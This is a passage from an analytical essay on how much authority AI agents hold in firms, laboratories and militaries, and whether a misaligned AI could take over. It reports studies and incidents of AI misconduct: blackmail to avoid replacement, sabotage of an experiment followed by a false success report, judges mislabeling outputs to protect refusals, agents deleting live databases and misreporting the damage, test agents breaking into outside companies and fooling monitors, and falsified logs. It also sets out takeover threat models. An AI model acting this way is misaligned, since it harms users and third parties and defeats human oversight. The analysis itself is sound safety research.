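The strongest evidence on approval in ordinary firms comes from software development. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, analyzed 300 million work events at 718 firms, using differences in when the firms adopted AI coding tools. Agents made coding more productive, but the firms' software output didn't rise to match. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. People were evidently still checking the AI's code, which used up some of the gain. A manager with a growing queue of changes awaiting review can hire more reviewers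 or let AI approve the simpler changes.

Nobody has measured how much code AI writes across the industry, as EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) points out. Company figures vary widely and are based on different measures. Microsoft's chief executive said in April 2025 that AI wrote 20–30% of the code in some projects, while Meta wanted agents to assist with 55% of code changes in certain groups by the end of that year, according to TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code*.

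There is less evidence about AI systems' access to money. Software has handled money on its own for years, but in narrow roles. In December 2016, the insurer Lemonade's claims software approved and paid a claim for a stolen coat in three seconds. Software in a narrow role can still cause large losses. In August 2012, faulty trading software cost the American broker Knight Capital about $440 million in roughly 45 minutes. A general-purpose agent with similar payment rights could also write the email justifying the payment.

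There are few public figures on how many firms let AI agents make payments, trade, approve claims or change running systems. The Census figure doesn't separate such firms from those that use AI only to write advertisements.

### The distance between use and authority

The table lists some of these deployments, each at the highest level of access that public evidence supports. A few placements are judgment calls, especially where an institution has described an AI's work but not its permissions.

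| Level | Code | Money | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | The US National Security Agency reportedly uses AI to scan for software flaws | No prominent public case | GenAI.mil agents work with sensitive unclassified data |
| Proposing | Coding assistants suggest code to programmers | Codex produces work for OpenAI's finance staff | AI reportedly ranks targets for US forces |
| Acting with approval | Google's developers review the 75% of new code that AI generates | OpenAI trained its Operator agent to ask before buying | No prominent public case |
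| Acting alone | Claude takes most single actions at Anthropic without human approval | Lemonade's software pays some insurance claims | DeepMind's agents choose experiments and spend part of its computing budget |

AI systems already hold important roles in the leading laboratories. They write most of the code, choose some of the experiments, and take far more actions than people can check. This supports Kokotajlo's premise that trust brings access, though people still set the direction of research. Public evidence shows that AI systems in the US military have wide access to sensitive data, but not that they have authority to act on it alone. Most businesses make only limited use of AI, and unsupervised control of money by general-purpose agents appears to be rare or at least poorly documented.

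The gap could close quickly in the laboratories, since the share of Anthropic's research led by Claude rose from under 1% to 26% in six months. Signs of this would include a fall in DeepMind's 88% or in the share of OpenAI's longer tasks that need human intervention. Any rise from zero in Anthropic's fully autonomous work would be a clearer sign. DeepMind could also report the share of computing power that its agents control. All the laboratories could report how often reviewers reject AI's work. An approval rate near 100% may mean that the work is excellent or that nobody is reading it, so the laboratories could also report how often reviewers catch faults planted to test them.

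For governments, the most useful number would be how many AI agents can act without approval at each impact level. For businesses, it would be the share that let AI spend money without approval, along with the usual spending limit. The Census Bureau could collect both business figures by adding two questions to its existing survey.

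## How AI systems have behaved when given legitimate access

An AI system with wide access does harm only if it uses that access badly. Evidence about how such systems use their access comes from fictional and real workplaces, and from security tests that went wrong. This evidence deserves more weight the more closely its setting resembles ordinary work.

An AI agent can damage its employer through error, recklessness or the pursuit of power. It makes an error when it misreads the situation and would have acted differently if it had known the facts. It is reckless when it has good reason to think a step is harmful or forbidden but takes it anyway because doing so might finish the job. It pursues power when it gathers access and resources that its task doesn't call for, or protects its own position. Investigators can sometimes tell these apart by rerunning the agent with the facts changed,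 which an employer can't do with a human employee. An agent that made an error should stop once it has the facts, while a reckless one may carry on. Kokotajlo's argument is about AI that pursues power, but recklessness can also do a lot of damage.

### The email agent that turned to blackmail

In June 2025, Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a study of 16 models from several developers. Each model worked as the email agent of a fictional company, with permission to read and send messages on its own. In the best-known scenario, the agent learned from the company's email that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta did so in 80%. The study found "malicious insider behaviors" in models from every developer in at least some cases.

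The researchers varied two conditions: the threat of replacement, and a conflict between the agent's assigned goal and the company's new direction. Either condition alone led some models to misbehave, but models almost never did so when both were absent. Other versions gave the agent a chance to pass secrets to a competitor or, in a deliberately extreme case, to cancel an emergency alert and let the executive die. Explicitly telling the models not to use personal affairs as leverage made blackmail less common but didn't end it.

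In these experiments, AI models acted to protect their own positions. But the researchers had designed the scenario so that blackmail was nearly the only way for the agent to get what it wanted, and they knew of no such case in real use. An agent in a real office would usually have more ordinary options, such as writing to the executive's boss.

The results are also out of date. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that no Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in this test. Anthropic first tried training a model on thousands of examples of an AI resisting similar temptations. In experiments with Claude Sonnet 4, this only cut misbehavior from 22% to 15% of runs. Adding reasoning about the values at stake cut it to 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the model advised people about their own ethical dilemmas, worked equally well. Those conversations look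 little like the test, so the model probably learned something more general than how to pass it.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a longer account of the same work, warns that training a model on the test can reduce misbehavior there without fixing the wider problem, which then becomes harder to detect. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 this way. The model almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved far more often than later models in unfamiliar situations. It may also have done well partly because it recognized the test. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that its blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7% when researchers suppressed internal signs that it knew it was being tested.

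### What newer models do in newer tests

Lynch and colleagues tested 14 recent models from six developers for other failures, though they did not run every test on every model. They gave the models simulated jobs with authority over files, records or messages, and counted how often each model misused that authority.

| Simulated job | Misconduct counted | Highest rate | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|
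| Research agent at an AI company | Secretly altering an experiment | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 11 of 20 runs | Kimi K2.6, 1 of 20; ten other models, none |
| Assistant on a startup founder's laptop | Altering records to hide evidence against him | DeepSeek V4, 20 of 20 runs | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, none |
| Assistant to an AI company's safety team | Sending confidential information outside | Claude Opus 4.7, 3 of 20 runs | Six models, 1 of 20 each; six others, none |
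| Judge of other models' behavior | Giving a wrong label when the right one would train away a refusal | Claude Mythos Preview, 86% of answers | GPT-5.5, 11% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro behaved most like a disloyal employee. In one run, it objected to a planned experiment on another model and learned that the project lead's decision was final. It then replaced the experiment's inputs with blank ones, so the experiment did nothing but appeared to succeed, and it reported success to the team. It admitted the change only when the lead asked pointed questions before release. Several other models also interfered without permission but told the team, which gave people a chance to undo the changes. Claude Opus 4.6 did this in 13 of 20 runs.

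In the founder's laptop test, the models mostly went wrong by obeying a dishonest user. GPT-5.5 sometimes made the opposite mistake and warned investors from the founder's own laptop after he had told it to stop.

The labeling test matters most for companies that use AI to check AI. Each model read transcripts in which a Claude model had refused an order on ethical grounds, such as helping with mass surveillance, and had to label whether that model had followed its instructions. The correct label was "non-compliant". But when Lynch and colleagues told the judges that this label would help train such refusals away, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 86% of the time. When they said that a "compliant" label would have that effect, it gave the wrong label 17% of the time. For Claude Opus 4.8, the rates were 74% and 3%. A stricter definition of compliance and an option to decline each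 greatly reduced the problem, but neither eliminated it.

This weakens separation of duties. If a research agent sabotages an experiment out of moral objection, a judge that shares the objection may decide not to report it. Lynch and colleagues point out that both behaviors occurred in their tests, though they did not observe them together.

Restricting an agent's permissions can also fail if a person is willing to act for it. In one run of the safety-team scenario, Claude Opus 4.5 believed that its company had published a misleading safety claim. Management told it to drop the matter, and the company's systems blocked its emails to outsiders. Claude then gave the evidence to a frightened junior researcher and helped her draft a question for a channel that other companies read. It told her more than once that she didn't have to act. This led to the disclosure that the block was meant to prevent.

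These rates can't be used to rank the models. Lynch and colleagues were searching for failures and adjusted their scenarios against particular models, so a clean result may mean only that they hadn't found a scenario that makes that model misbehave. Twenty runs is also a small sample, since a model that misbehaves one time in ten would have about a 12% chance of not misbehaving in any of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro also remarked in 12 of its 20 runs of the sabotage scenario that it might be in a test.

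None of the three explanations quite fits the sabotage and the mislabeling. The models understood what their operators wanted and overrode it for what they took to be good moral reasons. A system that secretly changes an experiment, or influences how its maker trains later models, has taken a decision away from the people responsible for making it, even though this isn't in itself a bid for power.

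### Damage during ordinary work

Documented damage from everyday work is less dramatic. In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with an AI agent from Replit, a company that sells coding tools, when the agent deleted his live database. He had told it to make no changes, but its permissions didn't prevent the deletion. The agent then told him, wrongly, that he couldn't restore the data. Replit's chief executive apologized and promised to keep the databases that agents work on separate from live ones.

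In April 2026, a coding agent took nine seconds to delete the live database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for rental businesses. The agent, Cursor running on Claude Opus 4.6, had hit a problem with credentials in a test system. It searched files unrelated to its task, found an access token and used it to delete the wrong storage, Botcrawl reports. The disruption lasted more than 30 hours, but PocketOS eventually recovered the data, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds*.

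This case is on the border of authorized access. The agent could open the files, but nobody had given it the token for this job. The OECD incident database entry *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) describes the deletion as a mistake. That seems right, though going through unrelated files for a credential looks more like recklessness. As Landymore noted in Futurism, the founder's account relies heavily on the AI's own explanation. This makes the motive hard to establish, because a language model can produce a fluent confession whether or not it is accurate.

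Claude Opus 4.6 had behaved similarly at Anthropic. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* reports that during internal pilot use, the model aggressively acquired authentication tokens and, in rare cases, sent emails without authorization to complete a task.

Such acts appear to make up a small share of what the models do. According to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on the model's safety documentation, Anthropic's monitoring caught Claude Mythos Preview getting around restrictions in less than 0.01% of its outputs and found no long-term strategic deception. Still, at a rate of 0.01%, a company whose agents produced a million outputs a day would have 100 incidents daily, and one deleted database can matter more than thousands of harmless shortcuts.

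In the closest real parallel to the blackmail experiment, an AI agent submitted a code change to matplotlib, a free charting library, and a volunteer reviewer rejected the change. Lynch and colleagues recount that the agent then published a personal attack on the reviewer to pressure him into reversing his decision. The agent was an outsider with no authority over the library, but whoever ran the agent had given it the means to publish.

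### Anthropic's tests that reached real companies

The most serious known incidents happened while AI companies were testing how well their models could hack. Anthropic published an assessment of four of them in September 2026. In each, Claude had permission to attack a practice target and had been told that it had no internet access. But a mistake in the setup, which an outside partner had built, gave Claude internet access.

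| Model | What it did | How it interpreted the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Kept stating that it was in a simulation |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company with a name like its fictional target's, copied user data and deleted records | Saw that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
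| Internal research model | Broke into unrelated organizations' accounts | Took the internet for a replica, then stopped when it realized its mistake |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic has not yet analyzed this in depth |

Anthropic disclosed the first three cases on July 30, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and described them as closer to operational failures. It said the models had apparently attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated. By September, Anthropic had withdrawn that explanation, and it now says it relied too much on what the models said they believed.

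Anthropic changed its view partly because of experiments that reran the models from partway through each incident. When researchers added clues that Opus 4.7 had no authorization to attack the company, the model went ahead much less often. So the attack was partly a mistake, though a careless one, because the model had hardly checked. Stronger hints that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but they had little effect on what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic calls this "biased reasoning", meaning that the model interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue. The internal research model had stopped by itself in the original incident, but it kept attacking in most reruns, so the good outcome may have been luck.

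The bias also affected one of the safeguards. Anthropic tested whether a monitor that reviews agents' work after the fact would have caught Mythos 5. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because it accepted the model's written reasoning that the targets weren't real. When the researchers showed it only the actions and their results, it flagged about half. Other Anthropic safeguards, which were switched off for these tests, would have blocked the attack.

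In a simulated version of the exercise, Claude Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 still did so in 31% and 33% of runs. The simulation was designed to provoke such behavior, so these rates don't apply to ordinary work. The models acted harmfully only when they had said that something about the situation was fake. They were right, so the result doesn't show what they would do if they mistook a real situation for a fake one.

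In the four incidents, Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence and no goal beyond the assigned exercise. It also searched about 481 million transcripts for similar cases and found no others as severe. METR is now investigating the incidents independently.

In a separate case, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 an internet connection for a test, and the model used it to take a series of unauthorized actions, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Better isolation from the internet would not have been a solution, because the connection was part of the test.

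### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

OpenAI's case was larger and involved many agents at once. In July 2026, the company was testing several models on hacking exercises, including a powerful unreleased research model. The agents were supposed to work alone and offline, but they had legitimate access to an internal service for installing software, and they misused it to exchange messages and reach the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the first message to a training run in May.

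The agents' activity first harmed OpenAI, overloading the service and causing an outage by July 4. OpenAI repaired the service and resumed the tests, and within days the agents were exchanging messages again. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, where they ran their own code on dozens of servers and obtained some private data. They also gained full administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. Before anyone had publicly connected the attack on Hugging Face to OpenAI, Hugging Face said that an autonomous AI agent system had driven it "end to end", according to DIGIT.

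The stuck agents were mostly working on the 198 exercises, out of 898, that OpenAI's models had never solved. Many had already obtained the answers by cheating, but they wrongly believed that the scoring program would reject an answer without a legitimate solution. So they kept attacking outside systems, which did not improve their scores.

Independent investigators from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, reached a similar view. Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt summarizes their inquiry in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents used the message board, and 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, most often to learn how to fool the scoring program. Some agents falsified parts of their own work logs, mainly to make cheating look legitimate, but they rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. OpenAI limited the inquiry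 to one week of agent behavior, so the investigators couldn't judge the company's safeguards or response.

Some agents read the messages, called the attack unethical and refused to take part. Another hesitated because it had no permission to touch Hugging Face, but went ahead when a fellow agent posted "GO" with a deadline. It treated that message as authorization, although the other agent had no more authority than it did.

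Human oversight also failed. An OpenAI team had noticed messages and forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled the July outage didn't understand what the agents were doing. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed or failed to act on several such signs. It wasn't running its systems for monitoring agents' reasoning on these tests. OpenAI calculates that those systems would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. It also found that the tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold under the instructions and software that surround its public ChatGPT models, which is a good reason not to expect the same conduct from an office assistant.

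In another incident, outside this series of tests, OpenAI paused a pre-release model after it escaped its isolated environment and posted to GitHub, a code-sharing site, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Meta and Google have also confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN reported in August 2026 and The Indian Express in September.

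In the Hugging Face case and Anthropic's four cases, an AI system used by one organization intruded on another. OpenAI's agents could attempt the break-in only because OpenAI trusted its isolation measures and didn't monitor the agents closely enough.

### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

The Hugging Face agents became more dangerous by cooperating when they weren't supposed to. Agents can also do worse in teams that their employer has set up properly. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of the same model working toward a shared goal.

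One task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. They couldn't do both, so the test measured which goal they sacrificed. Some runs used a single agent, and others used a team of one manager and eight programmers, each responsible for a part of the program.

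With Claude Mythos Preview, the sepsis detection rate was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's. That is about 16 or 17 more missed cases among the 28 patients with sepsis in the test set. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 36 for Opus 4.7, but small for two less capable models. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A company therefore can't predict a team's behavior from one agent's behavior or from the team's results on another job.

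Much of the sepsis gap came from diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, to notice that it would harm patients, and to try to fix the harm they did notice. Those three differences statistically accounted for 84% of the sepsis gap, but much less of the gap on the news task.

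Group chats didn't reliably help, and neither did having agents review each other's work, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of the whole system's safety, with authority to change anyone's work, and to give the team a written safety specification. Adding a second agent as a checker may therefore do little for an employer if nobody is responsible for the safety of the whole system. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, so teams built on other models may behave differently.

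### How much of this is a pursuit of power?

Most of the documented damage came from errors or reckless pursuit of a task. The agents at Replit and PocketOS deleted data while trying to do their jobs. Mythos 5 and the Hugging Face agents went much further and ignored stronger evidence that they should stop, but they were still trying to complete an exercise or fool its scoring program.

This fits what METR had found before those incidents came to light. In its June 2026 progress report, METR judged that a small rogue deployment was plausible but that agents couldn't have hidden a large one from an active investigation. It also found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the work or appear to. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

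The Hugging Face case makes that last finding less reassuring. OpenAI reports that some agents turned from their own exercises to collecting credentials, information and access because these might be useful to the group. Instrumental convergence predicts this pattern. Here it grew out of an attempt to cheat on a test, and the agents were disorganized enough to get in each other's way. But they took over real servers, which would have been just as useful for a more ambitious goal.

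These incidents don't rule out an AI that is patiently hiding a long-term plan. The systems involved mostly left their reasoning in plain view and took large risks for trivial gains, which would be a poor strategy for such an AI. Their behavior is weaker evidence about models that nobody has caught doing anything. Stronger evidence of scheming would be an agent that quietly kept extra access after its task had ended, when it could no longer improve its score.

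## Whether an AI with inside access must still get past outside defenses

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were insiders at OpenAI but outsiders at Hugging Face, so they had to break in. The three positions differ most on whether a far more capable AI would still have to do so. Kokotajlo expects an AI trusted by its maker and the US government to hold "the better hand of cards", while Buterin thinks it might still fail against everyone else's defenses. Much depends on where the AI works, because no institution can give an insider everything it would need for a takeover.

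### A laboratory, a bank and a defense ministry

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) lists five things an AI outside human control would need to operate worldwide: datacenters, networks, robots, factories and electric power. Some of these might be enough for it to survive in one region. The list offers a rough way to compare AIs that have inside access.

An AI inside a leading laboratory has computing power and often helps train its own successor, but it has little else that a takeover would require. A utility supplies the electricity, a manufacturer supplies the chips, and a cloud company often provides the datacenter and can switch the machines off. The AI would also need some way to defeat or win over armed forces. If it had to do all this itself, it would face another institution's defenses at nearly every step.

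But a laboratory also sells its models. If a misaligned AI shaped the goals of the next model, the bank and the ministry might install that model themselves. In 2020, similarly, about 18,000 organizations installed an update from the software company SolarWinds in which hackers had hidden a back door. Because the update came from a trusted supplier, the customers' firewalls let it in. This route into other institutions is the best reason to worry about laboratories first. Even so, the new model would start with only the permissions each customer gave it. A model that sorts a bank's complaints, for example, can't move the bank's reserves.

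An AI inside a bank may have authority over money, which can buy several of the things on Gruetzemacher's list, but the money has to pass through other institutions first. In February 2016, hackers got hold of the credentials that Bangladesh's central bank used to send payment orders, and they sent the Federal Reserve Bank of New York 35 orders totaling $951 million. The orders seemed to come from a legitimate customer, but the New York Fed still blocked 30 of them, and another bank stopped a $20 million transfer after noticing a misspelled name. The thieves got away with about $81 million. Luck played a part, since some orders attracted attention only because a branch's address contained the word "Jupiter", which was also on a sanctions list.

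Even $81 million would be useful to an AI. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour per chip, it would pay for about 4,600 advanced chips for a year. That is plenty to keep copies of a model running, but far too little to match a leading laboratory.

A defense ministry is closest to the force that a takeover would eventually need. An AI there might see war plans, manage supplies or rank targets, but it would still need people and machines to carry out its orders. In August 1991, the Soviet defense minister, the head of the KGB and the interior minister tried to seize power together, but the coup collapsed within three days, partly because officers balked at storming the Russian parliament building. An AI that worked through human soldiers would run the same risk, but one that commanded drones directly would not. Gruetzemacher therefore suggests that robots should have a hardware check that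 stops them from working unless a facility under human control regularly renews their authorization. Other countries' armies would remain an obstacle in either case.

An AI can cause a disaster without taking over, however. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them. People can lose control at one level and keep it at a higher one, so a bank could lose control of its payments while the country's government kept working. They can also lose control through disruption alone, without any AI gaining it. An AI inside a bank might be unable to take over the country but still stop a million people's wages, and other banks' defenses wouldn't prevent that.

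To take over, though, an AI inside any of these institutions would need something from another institution that hasn't authorized it. That requirement offers no protection if the same AI is also inside the other institution.

### When five institutions share a model

Suppose a takeover needs misaligned insiders in five institutions: a laboratory, a bank, a defense ministry, a power company and a telephone network. Suppose also that each has a 5% chance of having one. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates. If the five chances are independent, the chance of a misaligned insider in all five is

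0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 ≈ 0.0000003

or about 3 in 10 million. If all five run one model that is misaligned either everywhere or nowhere, the chance is 5%, which is 160,000 times higher.

Real arrangements would probably fall in between. Three of the institutions might use one model and the other two a different one. Or all five might buy from different companies that train on similar data with similar methods, so a shared flaw could affect every model. The last row of the table assumes a 1% chance of such a flaw and keeps each model's total risk at 5%.

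| Arrangement (illustrative) | Chance that all five are misaligned | Chance that at least one is |
|---|---|---|
| Five independent models | About 3 in 10 million | 23% |
| Two independent models, split three and two | 0.25% | 10% |
| One model everywhere | 5% | 5% |
| Five models with a 1% chance of a common flaw | About 1% | 19% |

In the last row, only a fifth of each model's risk is shared, but that fifth accounts for nearly all of the 1% chance that all five models fail together. Buying from five companies instead of one therefore makes joint failure only five times less likely. If the models' failures were independent, it would be 160,000 times less likely.

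As the right-hand column shows, five independent models are more than four times as likely as one shared model to include at least one that is misaligned. Diversity is therefore safer if a takeover needs all five institutions and more dangerous if it needs only one. Kokotajlo's view is close to the second case, since he thinks the leading laboratory's AI could win from inside that laboratory if it is far enough ahead.

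### How alike the models are

Models from different companies often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, each question had three wrong answers, so two models guessing at random among them would agree a third of the time. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same answer 60% of the time on average. On a second leaderboard, with more answers to choose from, the figure was 42%, against about 13% for random guessing. Random guessing is a weak baseline, though, because people also find some wrong answers more tempting than others.

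Models from the same company made more similar mistakes. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. The institutions in the example would all want the best models available, so they would be choosing among the models whose mistakes were most alike.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm instead used an AI model chosen at random from 20, about 20% got none. Five or six firms ranking at random would have produced the same result, so the 20 firms' rankings varied much less than independent rankings would have. Some of the agreement is presumably justified, since a poorly qualified applicant should do badly everywhere.

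*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a similar pattern in forecasting. On 568 questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Averaging the forecasts of three equally accurate forecasters with that correlation would reduce the squared error by only about 15% compared with using one forecaster. With a correlation of 0.2, which is typical of human forecasters, the reduction would be 53%. The human figure comes from earlier research on other questions, so the comparison is loose.

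Both papers measured mistakes rather than goals, and two models can misread the same chemistry question without having the same goals. The Claude models that mislabeled other Claude models' refusals are closer to the danger, because the checker apparently shared the other model's values.

Institutions also depend on the same suppliers, whatever AI they use. In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software, which had authorized access to the computers it protected, crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, including many at airlines, hospitals and banks. In October 2025, a fault at an Amazon cloud site in Virginia disrupted both Lloyds Bank and Britain's tax authority. The next month, the European Union's financial supervisors named 19 technology companies as critical to the financial sector, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Much less is publicly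 known about which AI models these institutions run. Kokotajlo expects concentration among AI companies to increase, because a leading company could merge with its rivals or drive them out of business with better products.

### Why a second AI may approve the first one's mistake

Correlated errors weaken approvals inside an institution in the same way. Suppose the furniture maker's payment agent accepts 5% of false invoices, and a second AI that checks them would also miss 5% on its own. If their errors are independent, 0.25% of false invoices get paid. If the checker misses half of the false invoices the agent accepted, 2.5% get paid. If the checker is a copy of the agent reading the same file, the figure could be close to 5%.

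Kim and colleagues observed this effect when they used one model to grade others. The judge overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too. The effect was strongest for models from the judge's own company. The judge also underrated models more accurate than itself, since it marked their right answers wrong when it couldn't answer correctly itself. An employer that has a cheap model supervise an expensive one may therefore get a checker that passes shared mistakes and rejects some good work.

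A checker from another company should help somewhat. It would help more if the checker also used different information, so that a forged file couldn't deceive both.

### Whether rival AIs would cooperate

Five misaligned insiders pose a combined threat only if they cooperate, and AIs from different makers may want incompatible things. In the discussion under Kokotajlo's post, a commenter, GideonF, suggested that one misaligned AI might prefer to side with humanity. It could use humanity's resources to defeat two rivals in return for, say, 80% of the future, instead of splitting the future three ways with other AIs.

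Thane Ruthenis, another commenter, replied that humans couldn't enforce such a bargain against a superintelligence, and that it would betray them once they stopped being useful. Lukas Finnveden doubted that humanity would credibly offer so much.

Ruthenis has the stronger argument about grand bargains with a superintelligence. Smaller bargains with weaker AIs are easier to defend. If a bank's AI reports that a power company's AI has asked it for an odd favor, the bank can check the messages and needs to promise very little in return. The Hugging Face incident is little evidence of how readily rivals would cooperate, because all the agents worked for one company.

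Correlation raises the risk even if the AIs might not cooperate. If five misaligned AIs had only a one-in-ten chance of cooperating, the 1% in the last row of the table would fall to 0.1%. That is still about 3,000 times the figure for five independent models that were certain to cooperate.

### Checking a defense built by an AI that nobody trusts

Ruthenis also thought that any tool a hostile superintelligence supplied for checking its promises would be faulty. He included tools that came with mathematical proofs, because he expected the AI to write proofs that exploited bugs in the proof checker or misled human readers. Proofs are a good test of his claim because they are the clearest case of work that people can accept from an author they distrust.

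A machine-checked proof about a program starts with a specification, an exact statement of what the program must do. A human or an AI then writes an argument that the program meets the specification, in steps small enough for a computer to follow. A short program called a kernel checks each step against fixed rules of logic and rejects the proof if any step fails. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that this suits AI well, because the checker rejects any nonsense a model writes and the model has to try again. The check also works whatever the proof writer's motives, just as anyone can check a completed sudoku without knowing who filled it in.

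Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the largest demonstration so far of Claude writing such proofs. The project, a collaboration with the company Theorem, covered 123 open-source libraries, which are packages of code that other programs reuse. It began with existing tests from Google's OSS-Fuzz project, which runs programs on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to find crashes. These tests can reveal bugs but can't rule them out, because there are more than 10²⁴⁰ possible inputs of just 100 bytes.

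According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude proved that 239 test programs built from these libraries will exit normally on every input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The kernel of the Rocq proof system checked the proofs. The work took a few weeks, and Claude also patched bugs it found along the way, some of which had gone unnoticed for years.

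Suppose Claude had wanted to leave a memory flaw in one of these libraries for later use. If any input under 64 megabytes could trigger the flaw through a tested entry point, the statement to be proved would be false, and a correct kernel would reject every attempted proof. The proofs are about the compiled program that the machine runs, so nobody has to trust the compiler that produced it.

The proofs apply to RISC-V chips, which are much less common than the x86 chips in most desktop computers and servers. On October 30, eight days after Anthropic's announcement, the security firm Zellic announced a proof covering a complete x86 program running on Linux. Leip believes it is the first published proof of its kind (*Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, 2026). These methods are therefore getting closer to covering the machines that banks and ministries use.

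### What a proof leaves open

A proof covers only what its specification states. A library that reads invoices could drop a decimal point and turn $400.00 into $40,000 without crashing. EconoTimes notes that the proofs don't rule out other bugs in the libraries. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, wants people to name the verified properties instead of calling software "formally verified". He points out that even celebrated examples, such as the seL4 operating system kernel, turned out to have bugs.

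The proof also relies on things it doesn't check. In the Anthropic project, these include mathematical models of the chip and of Linux, and the real chip or Linux may behave differently. When the Ethereum Foundation announced proofs about SP1, a system that certifies that a program ran correctly, it listed what those proofs rely on, including the formal description of the chip, the tools that translate code for the proof checker, any assumptions, and the theorem statements themselves.

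The last item matters most if the AI is untrustworthy, because an AI that can't prove a false statement could still prove a true but useless one. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part is deciding what to prove. Their company sells verification services, but their point holds regardless. A pseudonymous developer, gasstationmanager (2026), in *Updates*, recommends keeping the theorem statements in a separate folder, using independent tools to confirm that the proofs establish exactly those statements, and having human experts sign off on the statements. Under this separation of duties, the AI may write the proof but shouldn't have the final say on what the proof has to show.

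Ruthenis's worry about bugs in the checker is realistic. Keles reports that people discussing new proofs in Lean, another proof system, already consider whether an AI might have exploited a flaw in Lean's kernel. But kernels are small enough for people to examine closely, and important proofs can be checked with a second, independently written kernel. The AI would then need an invalid proof that both accept. Ruthenis may still be right about a superintelligence, but for the models that exist now, a checked proof is better grounds for trust than anything else an AI can offer about its own work.

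Even a perfect proof about the payment software wouldn't have saved the furniture maker its $40,000, because the agent had a valid login. A specification could require a second approval for every payment, and a proof could show that the software always enforces this, but no proof about code can show whether the approver has looked at the invoice.

Other defenses have no such guarantee. An air filter with an internet connection could pass a particle test and switch off later, so a simple one is safer. Buterin also wants much better hardware verification, since secure software is little use on a chip with a hidden flaw. Researchers need a trial with thousands of people to learn whether an AI-designed vaccine works, and they may still miss rare or delayed harms.

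A test for misalignment is probably the hardest to check, because there is no agreed right answer to compare its results with. Eli Lifland, commenting on Kokotajlo's post, thought it was more important for humans to learn to evaluate alignment than to build an aligned human-level AI in time. If misaligned AIs had worked out how to evaluate alignment, they would have to keep humans from finding the method. Lifland thought a superintelligence could probably do this, but that having to do it might seriously constrain an AI only somewhat more capable than humans.

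People who distrust the AI that builds their defenses should therefore give it work they can check, such as code with a human-written specification, and do more of the rest themselves. Buterin also urges particular care with centralized defenses, because a powerful AI could take over a surveillance system meant to catch threats and turn it against the people it protects.

### Recovering after prevention fails

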